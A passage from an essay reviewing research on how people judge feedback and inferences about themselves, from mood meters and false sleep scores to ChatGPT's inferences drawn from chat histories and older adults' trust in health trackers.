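The label may have changed people's emotions or only their descriptions of them. Someone told that their body is showing stress may start to worry about it, which would make the reading true. This fits an earlier experiment that Hollis mentions, in which people who saw automatic feedback on their stress reported more stress than people who saw none. In other work, however, a device that falsely reported low stress helped its wearers.

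For her dissertation, Hollis had participants sit an exam while a wristband vibrated, supposedly to indicate stress. She told some that the band would help them reduce stress and others that it would help them know themselves accurately. Well-being did not differ between the two groups, nor did it differ between groups who used a mood-tracking app with similar framings for 21 days. Describing a device's purpose therefore seems to matter less than labelling its reading, although the comparison is loose because the two projects measured different outcomes.

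### When showing the workings helps

An obvious remedy is to show people how a system reached its result. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tried this with a new E-meter that used a real model. They trained the model on 6,249 short diary entries written and rated for mood by 164 people. It assigned weights to the 600 words that best predicted the ratings. On entries not used in training, the model explained a quarter of the variation in mood. Its average error was about 16 points on a gauge from 0 to 100.

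Forty-one people recruited online each wrote about 100 words on an emotional experience. Some saw only the meter, while others also saw each word coloured by how positive or negative the model rated it. Afterwards everyone rated how positive their text felt to them and how positive the meter had shown it to be. Springer and Whittaker call the difference between these two ratings "expectation violation".

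Across both groups, the median user rated the working meter "accurate", one step above the "slightly accurate" given to the random one. The participants and task differed between the two tests, so this gap is only suggestive. Still, a rating scale is a poor measure of accuracy if a random meter scores only one step below a trained model.

People who saw only the gauge judged it almost entirely by whether it agreed with them: the correlation between mismatch and perceived accuracy was −0.90. For people who saw the coloured words it was −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Springer and Whittaker fitted a regression to both groups together:

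perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74m − 1.41c + 1.06mc

Here m is the mismatch in points, and c is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for everyone else. Putting in values for m gives the following predictions.

| Mismatch | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Showing the workings lowered confidence when the meter agreed with the user and raised it when the meter disagreed. The lines cross at a mismatch of about 1.3 points. (With 41 people, the predictions for large mismatches rest on few cases.)

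Interviews with 12 students who had used the same system in an earlier study suggest how this happens. One had written about a best friend's arrest and thought the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy. When the colours appeared, the student saw that the meter had counted "best friend" as positive, and the result made sense. Another had assumed that the meter calculated the ratio of positive to negative words, but became less confident of this after seeing the colours. A third, who had seen only the gauge, suspected that it was all "fake fluctuation", although this was the working meter.

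From these results, Springer and Whittaker suggest that designers should think about when to explain, and that people mainly need an explanation when a system surprises them. They warn that revealing the workings of a highly accurate system may lower people's opinion of it. For consumer products, they consider hiding some of the complexity so that users stay confident in a rough idea of how the system works, but they would want a doctor using a decision aid to question it more.

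This advice aims to protect users' confidence, which seems wrong for a model of this quality. The model explains a quarter of the variation in mood, so a user who agrees with one result and gives the meter 7 out of 7 trusts it far too much. The coloured words brought that user down to 5.6, and they also stopped people from dismissing the model after one miss. All the predictions in the right-hand column are fairly close to the middle of the scale, where ratings of a mediocre model should be. Explaining only surprising results would also leave errors unchecked when they fit what users already believe. If the woman already half believes that stress is ruining her sleep, an explanation that attributes the problem to stress won't surprise her, and she will never ask to see what it was based on.

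Springer's later dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), studied university advisers who used a system that predicted which students were at risk. The advisers were judging other people's records rather than their own. Explanations could again polarise opinions of the system, and could undermine a prediction.

Springer and Whittaker showed only the workings of a real model, so they did not test whether coloured words would have exposed the random meter. The colours probably would have exposed it once users saw "father" in green in one sentence and in red in the next. Language models have no equally simple display. When a chat assistant describes how it reached a conclusion about someone's night, it writes a second explanation, which can go beyond the evidence just as the first one did.

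### False reports of a night's sleep

In RAND's *When My Sleep Tracker Glitched* (2025), a researcher who has studied sleep for 20 years describes waking up to a sleep score of 35% from a mattress that normally gave 90% to 95%. The low score came from a fault in the tracker, but before learning this the researcher was alarmed and wondered if they were getting sick.

Several experiments have produced this kind of reaction on purpose. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, told 50 college students about a new technique for measuring how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The researchers said that people who get less than 20% REM sleep tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory, and people who get more than 25% tend to do better. The students watched a display of their own brainwaves for five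 minutes, then watched the experimenter calculate a result. One group was told 28.7% and the other 16.2%, regardless of how they had slept.

The students then took a demanding attention test, in which they heard a recorded digit every 1.6 seconds and added each one to the digit before it. Students given the good result averaged 34.8 correct answers out of 50, and those given the bad result averaged 22.1. The students' own ratings of how deeply they had slept, which they gave before receiving any result, did not predict their scores.

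The experimenter in this first study knew which result each student had received and could have influenced them unintentionally, so Draganich and Erdal repeated the experiment with 56 students and a tester who did not know their results. The gap shrank from 12.7 points to 6.1, with averages of 32.2 and 26.2. Students with the good result also did better at listing words that begin with a given letter (51.0 words against 43.9). The groups did not differ reliably in matching symbols to numbers or in repeating strings of digits, though the researchers had expected no difference in the digit task.

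Some students may have behaved as they thought they should. Draganich and Erdal argue against this by citing two further groups of 29 students who received no false result and whose own ratings of their sleep did not predict their scores. But nobody had told those students that they had slept badly, so they had no such expectation to meet. A student who has just learned that a poor score is likely might try less hard, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a real change in ability. The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* also criticised the study's reasoning and pointed out that lost sleep affects stress hormones, metabolism and immunity. A false report of good sleep is unlikely to reverse those effects.

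Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that, at their usual time of getting up, displayed a false report of the night's sleep. By the evening, the 32 people with a bad report felt less alert than the 31 with a good one (a difference of 0.79 standard deviations) and more sleepy and fatigued (0.55). The difference in alertness means that a randomly chosen person with a good report would feel more alert than a randomly chosen person with a bad one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the reports had no effect. Positive mood also rose more over the morning in the group with good reports.

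The watch changed how awake people felt but had no detectable effect on their performance on a computer test of vigilance. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment with insomnia patients also found that their sense of how they had slept could change when their measured sleep did not. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, compared days after negative feedback about sleep (32 nights) with days after positive feedback (34 nights). A movement sensor recorded no difference in sleep, but after negative feedback the patients had more negative thoughts, felt sleepier, watched themselves more closely for signs of poor sleep and did more to protect themselves from its expected effects.

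A more recent experiment, *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022), found no effect from false sleep scores. After keeping a sleep diary for a week, 54 people each received an emailed score supposedly calculated from it. Some got 92 out of 100 with a smiling face, and the rest got 22 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score made no difference to how much their minds raced at bedtime, how they reported sleeping over the next week, or how anxious they felt. The group with the low score reported sleeping 455 minutes a night before receiving it and 463 afterward.

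This result limits the earlier findings without contradicting them. Robson and colleagues sent one email and looked at the nights that followed, while Gavriloff and colleagues asked people how they felt during the same day. People may also find a single emailed number easier to dismiss than a watch on the wrist or a brainwave display. Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may have some protection against bad feedback, but their sample is a poor test of that idea because the participants, who described themselves as good sleepers, averaged 9.28 on a standard questionnaire where a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep.

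The most consistent effect in these experiments is on how people say they feel, which could matter a good deal in daily life. Neuroscience News reported University of Warwick research in which people's own perception of their sleep mattered to their well-being, but the sleep efficiency recorded by a sensor did not. If so, a bad sleep score could make people feel worse the next day even when they had slept well.

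### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

People can also believe a reading because it is so general that it could hardly be wrong. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave a personality test to a class of 39 students. A week later he gave each student a character sketch supposedly based on their answers, but all 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book, including that the reader needed other people's admiration and was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

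Psychologists call people's tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves in particular the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The sketch was largely true of Forer's students, since most people want admiration and are sometimes reserved, but the students wrongly took its accuracy as a sign that the test had measured something about them. A statement that is true of 95% of people will feel right to about that many, whether it comes from a personality test, a horoscope or a watch.

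The random E-meter could seem accurate only by luck, but a Barnum statement fits almost everyone, and a language model can easily write one. For example, "You tend to sleep worse when you have a lot on your mind" would suit nearly every user of a sleep app. It becomes more convincing when it follows something specific, as in "You slept 5 hours, two fewer than usual, which tends to happen when you have a lot on your mind." The user can check the sleep figures and will find them correct, though the explanation is still generic. Forer's students were impressed by their sketches even without any correct personal figures in them.

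An app could test its explanations for this fairly easily by showing a user two explanations of the same night with the same correct numbers. One would contain the interpretation that the model wrote for this user, and the other an interpretation that it wrote for a stranger with a similar night. Someone who guesses will pick their own about half the time, and will get 15 or more right out of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. If most users do no better than guessing, the interpretations are not about them in any useful sense, even if users rate them highly. Forer's method of asking people to rate a single description would not reveal this.

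A good result on this test would not show that the explanations are sound. A model could mention the woman's job or children often enough for her to recognise her own explanations every time and still be wrong about why she slept badly.

### What agreement is worth

"It feels right" is therefore a weak reason to believe an inference about oneself, and how weak depends on how often wrong inferences also feel right. In the invented example from earlier, the woman has 18 short nights in 100 days, 6 of them after a stressful day. Suppose her assistant attributes all 18 to stress, and she recognises herself in 90% of the explanations for nights after a stressful day and in 60% of the others, because most days contain something she could call stressful if asked.

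She then agrees with about 5.4 of the 6 explanations that have the day right and with 7.2 of the 12 that have it wrong:

P(stressful day | she agrees) = 5.4 / (5.4 + 7.2) ≈ 0.43

Her agreement raises the chance that the day really was stressful from 33% to 43%, so the assistant is still more likely to be wrong than right. Her disagreement is more informative. She rejects 0.6 correct explanations and 4.8 incorrect ones, so when she disagrees, the chance falls to 11%.

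If the explanation also changes how the user remembers her day, her agreement becomes weaker evidence that the explanation is right. If she recognises herself in 90% of the wrong explanations as well as 90% of the right ones, her agreement leaves the chance that the explanation is right at 33%, where it started. The experiments with skin sensors and sleep scores suggest that feedback can influence people in this way. The same problem affects any study that asks people whether an inference about them is accurate, including the ratings that ChatGPT users gave in the study by Monteiro and colleagues.

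The calculation makes rejection look like the more useful signal, so it is worth looking at the people who resisted. There were not many. In Draganich and Erdal's two experiments, 13 of the 106 students with a false result admitted to minor scepticism, and even they said that they had not questioned its validity. (The experimenter judged belief partly from what students said once they knew about the deception, when some may have been embarrassed and others eager to look shrewd.)

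The second experiment showed a subtler sign of resistance. Among students given the bad result, those who had felt better rested beforehand tended to list more words (a correlation of 0.52). Among students given the good result, there was no such link (−0.07). Draganich and Erdal suggest that unwelcome news may have made students rely on their own sense of how they had slept. However, this idea rests on 27 students and one of four tests, and the bad result apparently lowered the same students' scores on the attention test.

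Hollis reports a similar pattern in her group's own studies, in which users strongly preferred positive information about themselves and doubted a system's accuracy when the information was negative. If this explains most resistance, users who reject a reading may be showing only that they dislike it, and they would rarely object to flattering errors.

Some of the people who doubted the working E-meter had a better reason. One had described a plainly negative experience, saw a gauge reading that didn't match, and called it highly inaccurate because "I specifically explained how awful I felt". This person could compare the result with a text and a clear memory, which the gauge could not change. Draganich and Erdal's students had nothing similar to compare their results with, because nobody can feel what percentage of a night was REM sleep.

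A person's sense that a claim about them is accurate is most reliable when they can check the claim against something fixed, such as a message they sent or the time their alarm went off. It is least reliable for claims about hidden stress and unnoticed emotions, which people in the survey most hoped a device would reveal. Claims about how rested they are fall in between. Many people who wear trackers check their scores against how rested they feel, but in the insomnia experiments that feeling partly depended on the score.

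A designer can protect the user's judgment by asking for it first. Draganich and Erdal collected their students' own ratings beforehand, but then had the experimenter tell them that such ratings bear little relation to actual sleep, to make the students rely less on themselves. A sleep app that tells users how poorly people judge their own sleep has the same effect, even if the statement is true. If the app instead asked "How did you sleep?" before it displayed a score, and saved the answer, the user would have at least one record of the night that the score could not have influenced.

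## What 18 ChatGPT users made of 215 inferences about them

ChatGPT users can check inferences about themselves against their chat history, a fixed record that people with a sleep tracker usually lack. Someone who reads that they may be socially isolated can open the messages behind the claim and judge whether those messages support it. In a study published in May 2026, Monteiro and colleagues gave 18 regular ChatGPT users that chance to find out which inferences people would accept and whom they would allow to use them.

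### From 3,746 messages to 215 ratings

Participants exported their ChatGPT histories and uploaded them to a web tool called the Reflective Layer. To finish within the session, the tool read at most 100 recent conversations per person and at most four of the user's messages from each, taken from the beginning and the end. GPT-4.1 Mini extracted observations and linked each to its source message. The tool then looked up related observations from other conversations, and a stronger model, GPT-5.1 Chat, used the whole set to write inferences, each with a confidence score. When later evidence supported or contradicted an inference, the model revised it.

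In one of the researchers' examples, the observation is that the user works as a software engineer at Google, and the inference is that the user probably earns $180,000 to $250,000. The link leads to the message about the job. Nothing in that message supports the salary estimate, which the model based on general knowledge of industry pay. Such a link lets users check the observation but not how the model got from it to the inference.

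The model also gave each inference a sensitivity score based on the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and the harm disclosure could do. These criteria come from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy norms depend on context, so sharing information can be harmless in one setting and violate someone's privacy in another. A patient who tells her doctor about a fever expects the nurse to hear of it, but would object if the doctor told her employer.

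The tool produced 9,973 observations and 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages in the 18 histories, or about 411 inferences per person and nearly two per message. Participants browsed their inferences for about 15 minutes, then picked one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychometric traits (such as personality and values), interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals. The tool added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. This made twelve per person, except for one participant who had only one inference about relationships.

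Participants therefore rated an unrepresentative 3% or so of the inferences. Half had stood out to someone, and the other half had the highest sensitivity scores. The percentages that follow describe only this selection, and nobody knows how participants would have rated the other 7,180.

### Comfortable on average

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how much they agreed with six statements about each inference, including "I am comfortable with the system having made this inference about me." Comfort averaged 3.97. After the ratings, they filled in a questionnaire about their feelings, averaging 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One participant compared the tool to a journal because it showed patterns they had not seen in the chat logs. Yet 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

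The two results are compatible. At least 37 of the 215 inferences received such a low rating, but that is about two in twelve for each person, which still leaves a high average. For a designer, the 14 people matter more than the average of 3.97, because an assistant that draws on hundreds of inferences about someone will eventually use one that the person dislikes. One participant traced the distress she reported afterwards to a single inference, a description of her perseverance under strain that the tool had based on chats about caregiving and demanding coursework. Reading it brought back memories of that time.

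Comfort depended strongly on whether an inference felt intrusive and whether it came as a surprise.

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Mean comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Lowest rating on both | 82 | 4.82 |

A regression confirmed that surprise and intrusiveness each affected comfort separately. With the other factor held constant, one extra point of surprise cut the odds of a higher comfort rating by about three-quarters, and one extra point of intrusiveness cut them by about four-fifths.

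The result for intrusiveness is less informative than it looks. Participants rated whether an inference "feels like a violation of my personal boundaries", and agreeing with that more or less means being uncomfortable. Surprise is separate from discomfort, so the gap between 1.74 and 3.17 is more interesting, although the second figure rests on only 12 inferences.

When an inference was both intrusive and surprising, participants objected to how the system could have reached it rather than to what it had concluded. Fifteen of the 18 raised this concern. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

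Designers could reduce surprise by telling users beforehand what a system can infer. People who see inferences about themselves every week may also become less surprised and rate them higher, even though the system still draws the same conclusions from the same chats. One 90-minute session can't show whether this happens, and seeing such inferences for the first time can also make people warier. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, had 465 people install an app that drew inferences from their contacts, calendar, location and ten of their photos. Afterwards, participants were less comfortable with giving apps access to such data, especially when they had found the inferences both accurate and unpleasant.

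### Wrong inferences and unwanted ones

Participants considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate and 34 inaccurate, and were neutral about the other 15. Monteiro and colleagues describe three groups of inferences that participants rejected in some way.

| Group | Accurate? | Objection | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstep | Yes | Not worth the system's knowing | 23 |
| Exposure | Yes | Uncomfortable | 15 |
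| Misrepresentation | No | Uncomfortable | 22 |

An accurate inference can be both useless and uncomfortable, so the first two groups may overlap. The three numbers add up to 60, but the groups contain between 45 and 60 different inferences, or 21% to 28% of the 215 rated.

Participants were uncomfortable with 9% of the accurate inferences (15 of 166) and about 65% of the inaccurate ones (22 of 34, if a rating of 1 or 2 counts as inaccurate). Radway and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Their participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, though the overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.263).

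An earlier study found a similar pattern. *"I know even if you don't tell me"* (Asthana, Im and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a system drew inferences about people to recommend public art to them. Participants were more restrictive about the use of sensitive or wrong inferences.

Inaccurate inferences about people seem to bother them at least as reliably as systems that find out too much, which are the usual worry about AI and privacy. But this may be partly because participants call an inference inaccurate if they dislike it. Users in Hollis's studies doubted a system more when it told them something bad about themselves.

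The accurate but unwanted inferences are harder to deal with, because better models will not remove them. Participants gave three kinds of reason for rejecting them. One, given by twelve people, was that an inference came from outside the part of life for which they used ChatGPT. A participant who used it mainly for work saw no need for it to remember family matters or "any sort of emotional things". *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 ChatGPT users doing software tasks, likewise found that some participants valued memory that kept a project going but were less comfortable when ChatGPT carried personal information into unrelated conversations.

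Nine people questioned whether the system needed the inference. One accepted a description of how she planned things but could not see why ChatGPT would need it. Only five objected because the content was sensitive. One of them had read an inference about legal records connected with gender identity, which felt like a violation in the current political climate. Another wanted to keep unpublished research ideas private. A filter built on a standard list of sensitive topics, such as health, religion and politics, would miss those ideas.

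Sensitivity mattered much more in the phone study, where 65.3% of participants' explanations for their discomfort with accurate inferences mentioned that the inference was sensitive or private. This is not surprising, because the app looked for diagnoses, political views and relationships, and imitated the methods of advertising companies.

### When one request becomes a trait

The participant who reacted so strongly to the inference about isolation objected to another inference for a different reason. ChatGPT had treated something she asked for once as a lasting pattern of behaviour. If she mentions something a single time, she said, "it just holds it as, like, a large core memory". Monteiro and colleagues call this an objection to evidential scope, meaning that the system had made a broad or stable claim on too little evidence.

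A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a second piece of evidence can add. Suppose that 5% of users are vegan. In any month, 60% of the vegans ask for a vegan recipe, and so do 5% of everyone else, perhaps because they have guests. Out of 10,000 users, 300 vegans and 475 others ask in the first month:

P(vegan | asked once) = 300 / (300 + 475) ≈ 0.39

If the months are independent, about 180 vegans and 24 others ask in both of two months:

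P(vegan | asked in both months) = 180 / (180 + 24) ≈ 0.88

An assistant that saved "User is vegan" after the first request would be wrong more often than right. If it waited for a request in a second month, it would be right almost nine times in ten. That figure treats the months as independent, but a parent with a vegan daughter will keep asking, so the true gain would be smaller. Five requests within one conversation would add very little, since they would all be about the same dinner.

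The Reflective Layer may have made this problem worse by reading only the beginning and end of each conversation. If a user explained halfway through that the recipe was for her sister, the tool could easily have missed it.

ChatGPT's own memory has gone beyond the evidence in the same way. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT data. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," a fair guess that does no harm if it is wrong.

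Health is more serious. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and report that ChatGPT's memory condensed temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. In both studies, ChatGPT had saved at least 95% of the entries without a request from the user. (Both looked for requests by searching for words such as "remember", and would have missed a request in other words.)

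Requiring more evidence does not help when the evidence is lopsided. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with an AI companion for about a month, then showed them a map of the topics and values it had extracted. One participant pointed out that someone who keeps talking about their job will leave an impression based only on the job. People consult a chatbot about whatever they need help with, so forty questions about divorce law may come from a lawyer, a novelist or someone whose marriage is ending. A system that only counts the questions will be very confident about which of these the user is, and may still be wrong.

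### Messages that are not about the user

Several of the inaccurate inferences in the study by Monteiro and colleagues came from text that did not describe the participant. One participant had pasted the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about them. The tool attached someone else's name to another participant. A third had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool inferred that they were interested in acting. Other errors arose because a second person used the same account, or because the tool read class assignments as lasting research interests.

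The same kind of mistake occurred in the phone study. From photos of a person beside a horse, the app inferred that the user owned or often rode one, but the rider was the user's daughter. Of the errors participants described in the inferences or the reasoning behind them, 11.9% were correct statements applied to the wrong person.

Participants in the ChatGPT study generally resisted inferences from material they had supplied for a task, even when the material was their own. They had not meant it as a description of themselves. The researchers' explanation is that a prompt belongs to a particular situation, but the system turns it into an inference that is supposed to hold in every situation.

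This is a good reason for caution, but it would not justify a ban. If Alice is ill and asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, then asks for a running plan the same evening, she would probably want the assistant to consider her illness. A system that ignored everything in task material, such as the email, could not do so. The assistant could consider her illness for a few days and then disregard it, which would suit both her request and her likely view of what the email was for.

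### What usefulness buys, and from whom

Participants were more comfortable with an inference when they thought it would be useful for the system to have (correlation 0.613). One participant said that if ChatGPT saved her time and gave her answers, she could put aside "being a little creeped out". The correlation may partly arise because people are more inclined to see something as useful if it doesn't bother them, but several participants explicitly described accepting some discomfort in exchange for usefulness.

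Participants were more comfortable with ChatGPT using the inferences than with others using them. They rated their comfort with three uses of each inference: by the AI platform to improve future conversations, by advertisers to show relevant ads, and by other tools to personalise actions on the user's behalf, such as drafting an email or scheduling an appointment. Average comfort was 3.75 for the platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for the action-taking tools. Even the nine participants with the strongest general privacy concerns gave the platform 3.56. Participants had chosen to deal with the platform and saw the others as third parties.

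The researchers also estimated how each of the other ratings affected comfort with each use. Converted into odds, one extra point had these effects:

| One more point of… | Platform | Advertisers | Action-taking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | odds × 2.4 | no clear effect | odds × 1.5 |
| Intrusiveness | odds × 0.5 | odds × 0.5 | odds × 0.6 |
| Surprise | no clear effect | odds × 0.6 | odds × 0.7 |
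| Accuracy | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Participants were more willing to let the platform use an inference when it was more useful, but usefulness had no effect on their attitude to advertisers. That makes sense, since they had rated how valuable the inference was for "the system", not for advertisers. The row for accuracy is easy to misread because accurate inferences also tended to be more useful (a correlation of 0.646), which makes the two effects hard to separate. Accuracy may well matter because it makes an inference useful.

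The gap between the ratings for advertisers and for third-party tools that act for users deserves little weight. Participants rated the two the same for 137 of the 215 inferences, and about half found the idea of such a tool too abstract to treat separately. Those who did distinguish the two wanted to approve each action before a tool took it, and feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition or trouble managing time.

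Each question also combined a recipient with a purpose, so it is unclear whether participants disliked advertisers receiving the inferences or the use of inferences for advertising. The difference matters because OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT that depend on the conversation, and when a platform picks the ad itself, the advertiser need never see the inference. Participants did not rate this arrangement or anything close to it, and the 3.75 rating for better conversations should not be read as consent to it.

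Comfort also varied with the type of inference. For use by the platform, it averaged 4.17 for inferences about interests and 3.11 for those about relationships. For use by advertisers, the averages were 2.89 and 2.09. In interviews, many participants distinguished between professional and personal matters. One described three zones: a private life that nobody should have access to, everyday tasks that the platform could see but not use for personalisation, and professional goals and interests, where personalisation was welcome.

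### Accept, correct, restrict, expire

Monteiro and colleagues use these preferences to derive controls for when a system generates an inference, retains it, or transmits it to someone else.

| Stage | Problem | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The inference rests on task material or thin evidence | Show it with the source messages, and let the user accept or reject it before use |
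| Retention | It is wrong | Correct or withdraw it |
| Retention | It is right but private | Keep it, but restrict its use |
| Retention | It belongs to one moment or task | Let it expire |
| Transmission | Someone else wants to use it | Ask for approval for each recipient and purpose |

The scheme fits the complaints well, and its distinction between correcting and restricting is useful. The participant with the unpublished research had nothing to correct, and a single switch for all personalisation would have made her choose between exposure and a less helpful assistant.

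Reviewing every inference would take users a lot of time. The tool produced an average of 411 inferences per person from a small part of their history. At 15 seconds each, that would take an hour and 43 minutes, and new ones would arrive every day. Approving every action by every outside tool would take even more time, and the researchers acknowledge that this could place an untenable burden on users.

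Standing rules, such as restricting inferences about relationships by default but allowing those about interests, would save effort. But participants differed so much within each category that such a rule would block many inferences they were happy with. Monteiro and colleagues leave designers to decide how to balance review and standing rules.

Expiry looks like the best place to start because it requires no effort from users. If an assistant dropped every inference from a single conversation after a week or two unless new evidence appeared, it would address the complaint about the one-off request and forget Alice's illness at about the right time. It would sometimes forget things people wanted it to keep, such as an allergy they mentioned once, so it would need an exception for facts that users ask it to remember. No one has tested such a rule on real users, but after a mistake, someone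 would usually just have to repeat themselves.

Thurrott (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had begun updating its memories in the background because, according to OpenAI, the older saved memories often became stale and relied on users to manage them. Users can now read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and type in corrections, much as Google lets users correct its assistant's conclusions about them.

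The "Don't mention this again" option resembles the proposed restriction, but OpenAI says it only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. The summary also may not include everything the memory can draw on, so users may never see some inferences and therefore can't reject them.

A better interface for corrections won't get users to fix errors they don't mind. In the phone study, someone whose income the app had overestimated was pleased, saying "I would like to have high income and have people think that." Another was content to appear more prestigious than they were. Users who correct only the errors that annoy them will end up with a flattering profile, and an assistant that relies on it may recommend a flat they can't afford.

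### A small sample and an eager tool

Of the 18 participants, 14 disliked at least one inference. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 91%, and this sample was not random. The participants lived in the United States, were between 18 and 54 years old and rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and 15 of them used a language model every day. People who were unwilling to upload their chat history to a research tool did not take part, and the researchers saw only what participants chose to share. All of this probably raised the comfort ratings. The phone study suggests that the link between accuracy and comfort holds for a wider group, but it too could recruit only people who were willing to hand over their data.

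The Reflective Layer shows what a model can infer from a history when told to infer as much as possible. ChatGPT's memory saves much less. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, it saved about one entry for every 11 user messages, while the research tool made nearly two inferences per message. A model judged that 77% of the saved entries repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, and that 9% had weak or no support.

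Typical ChatGPT users are therefore likely to see fewer bold inferences than the 18 participants did, at least in the list of saved entries. A model can also make an inference within an answer without saving it, and neither study could measure how often that happens.

The high share of accurate inferences is the least secure result, because an inference counted as accurate if the participant agreed with it, and nobody checked it independently. Participants could compare an inference with their own messages, which users of the random mood meter could not do, but the Barnum effect alone would lead them to accept a vague description.

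Yun and colleagues asked participants to read answers to personal questions, without knowing where each came from, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. Answers based on their own chats averaged 4.83, and answers designed to be their opposite 2.27. Answers from a random persona averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Using the chats clearly made answers sound more like the participants, but the random persona's answers already sounded fairly familiar to them.

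Monteiro and colleagues could have run the test suggested for sleep apps by mixing two or three inferences about a stranger into each participant's twelve. Participants would have noticed a false claim about their job at once, but they might have accepted "Perseveres under strain", because a person who has spent months asking a chatbot for help with coursework can find evidence for it in their own messages.

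## How people who wear health trackers come to trust or doubt them

People can check an inference drawn from their chats by rereading the messages, but few could interpret the pulse waves and movements behind a health tracker's reading. Wearers therefore need other ways to decide what to believe. In *Wearing Trust*, published in August 2026, Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, about how they do this. All had used a wearable or home monitor for at least four months, and about half had no more than a primary-school education.

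### Price, moving curves and a fast pulse

Before using a device, participants judged it by price, brand and looks. One who had to choose between two devices with similar screens bought the one that cost more than four times as much, because the other seemed "more like a toy". Once they were using a device, participants also judged it by how much it seemed to be doing. One suspected that a device showing only a heart-rate number was displaying made-up data, and preferred one with curves and graphs, but couldn't explain what the graphs meant. Another took a number that changed after a few steps as a sign of constant monitoring.

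These are poor signs of accuracy, since software can redraw a curve every second from bad data. The mood meter, whose readings were random, also responded as soon as people typed.

Participants took a slow screen, a dropped connection or a tight strap as evidence of how reliable the measurements were. After repeated disconnections, one participant did not "really dare to fully trust" the device's data, which was reasonable because disconnections can leave gaps in a record. Another no longer wanted to wear a device that felt tight and concluded that it was badly made. The tightness may have been a misleading clue, because optical sensors generally work better close to the skin.

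Over time, participants also compared readings with how their bodies felt. One believed a bad sleep score on days they felt tired and ignored it on other days. Another decided a device was accurate when it showed a high heart rate after a workout and they could feel their heart beating fast. A third trusted the readings while running but found them "a bit strange" while sitting. *Experiences of Wheelchair Users With Spinal Cord Injury With Self-Tracking* reports that Apple Watch users similarly trusted its calorie estimates only for the four wheelchair activities it supports, and some then tried to fit everything they did into one of the four.

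Exercise is a fair test of a heart-rate sensor because a racing heart is easy to feel, but it doesn't test the same watch's sleep score. Tiredness is a weak check on that score, because when people with insomnia were given false reports about their sleep, the reports changed how tired they felt. Wearers can also reject a correct reading because it doesn't match how they feel. One participant thought a high reading "a bit exaggerated" because they felt nothing unusual, but some heart-rhythm disorders cause no symptoms, so the readings that wearers can't feel may include some of the most useful ones.

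Meng and colleagues call the underlying problem an "observability gap". Wearers can see the price and the charts, but not the sensor's error rate, the lost data or the conditions in which the device fails. The researchers did not test the devices, so the study cannot show whether participants were right to trust them.

People who doubt a device do not always stop using it. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) collects cases from earlier research in which smartwatch data did not match the wearer's expectations. One person bought a heart-rate monitor to manage anxiety and gave it up after hearing that it was inaccurate. Another received a badge for 30,000 steps without wearing the watch, because it had counted vibrations from construction work. This person knew the figure was absurd but still felt motivated to walk another 5,000 steps for the next badge. Errors matter more when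 someone relies on a device to stay calm than when it only miscounts steps.

### What eight heart patients wanted from AI

*Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues, March 2026) looked at people with more at stake. Eight adults with cardiovascular disease, aged 64 to 82 and living in Austria, Britain and Sweden, kept a diary of their self-tracking for seven days and then gave interviews of about an hour.

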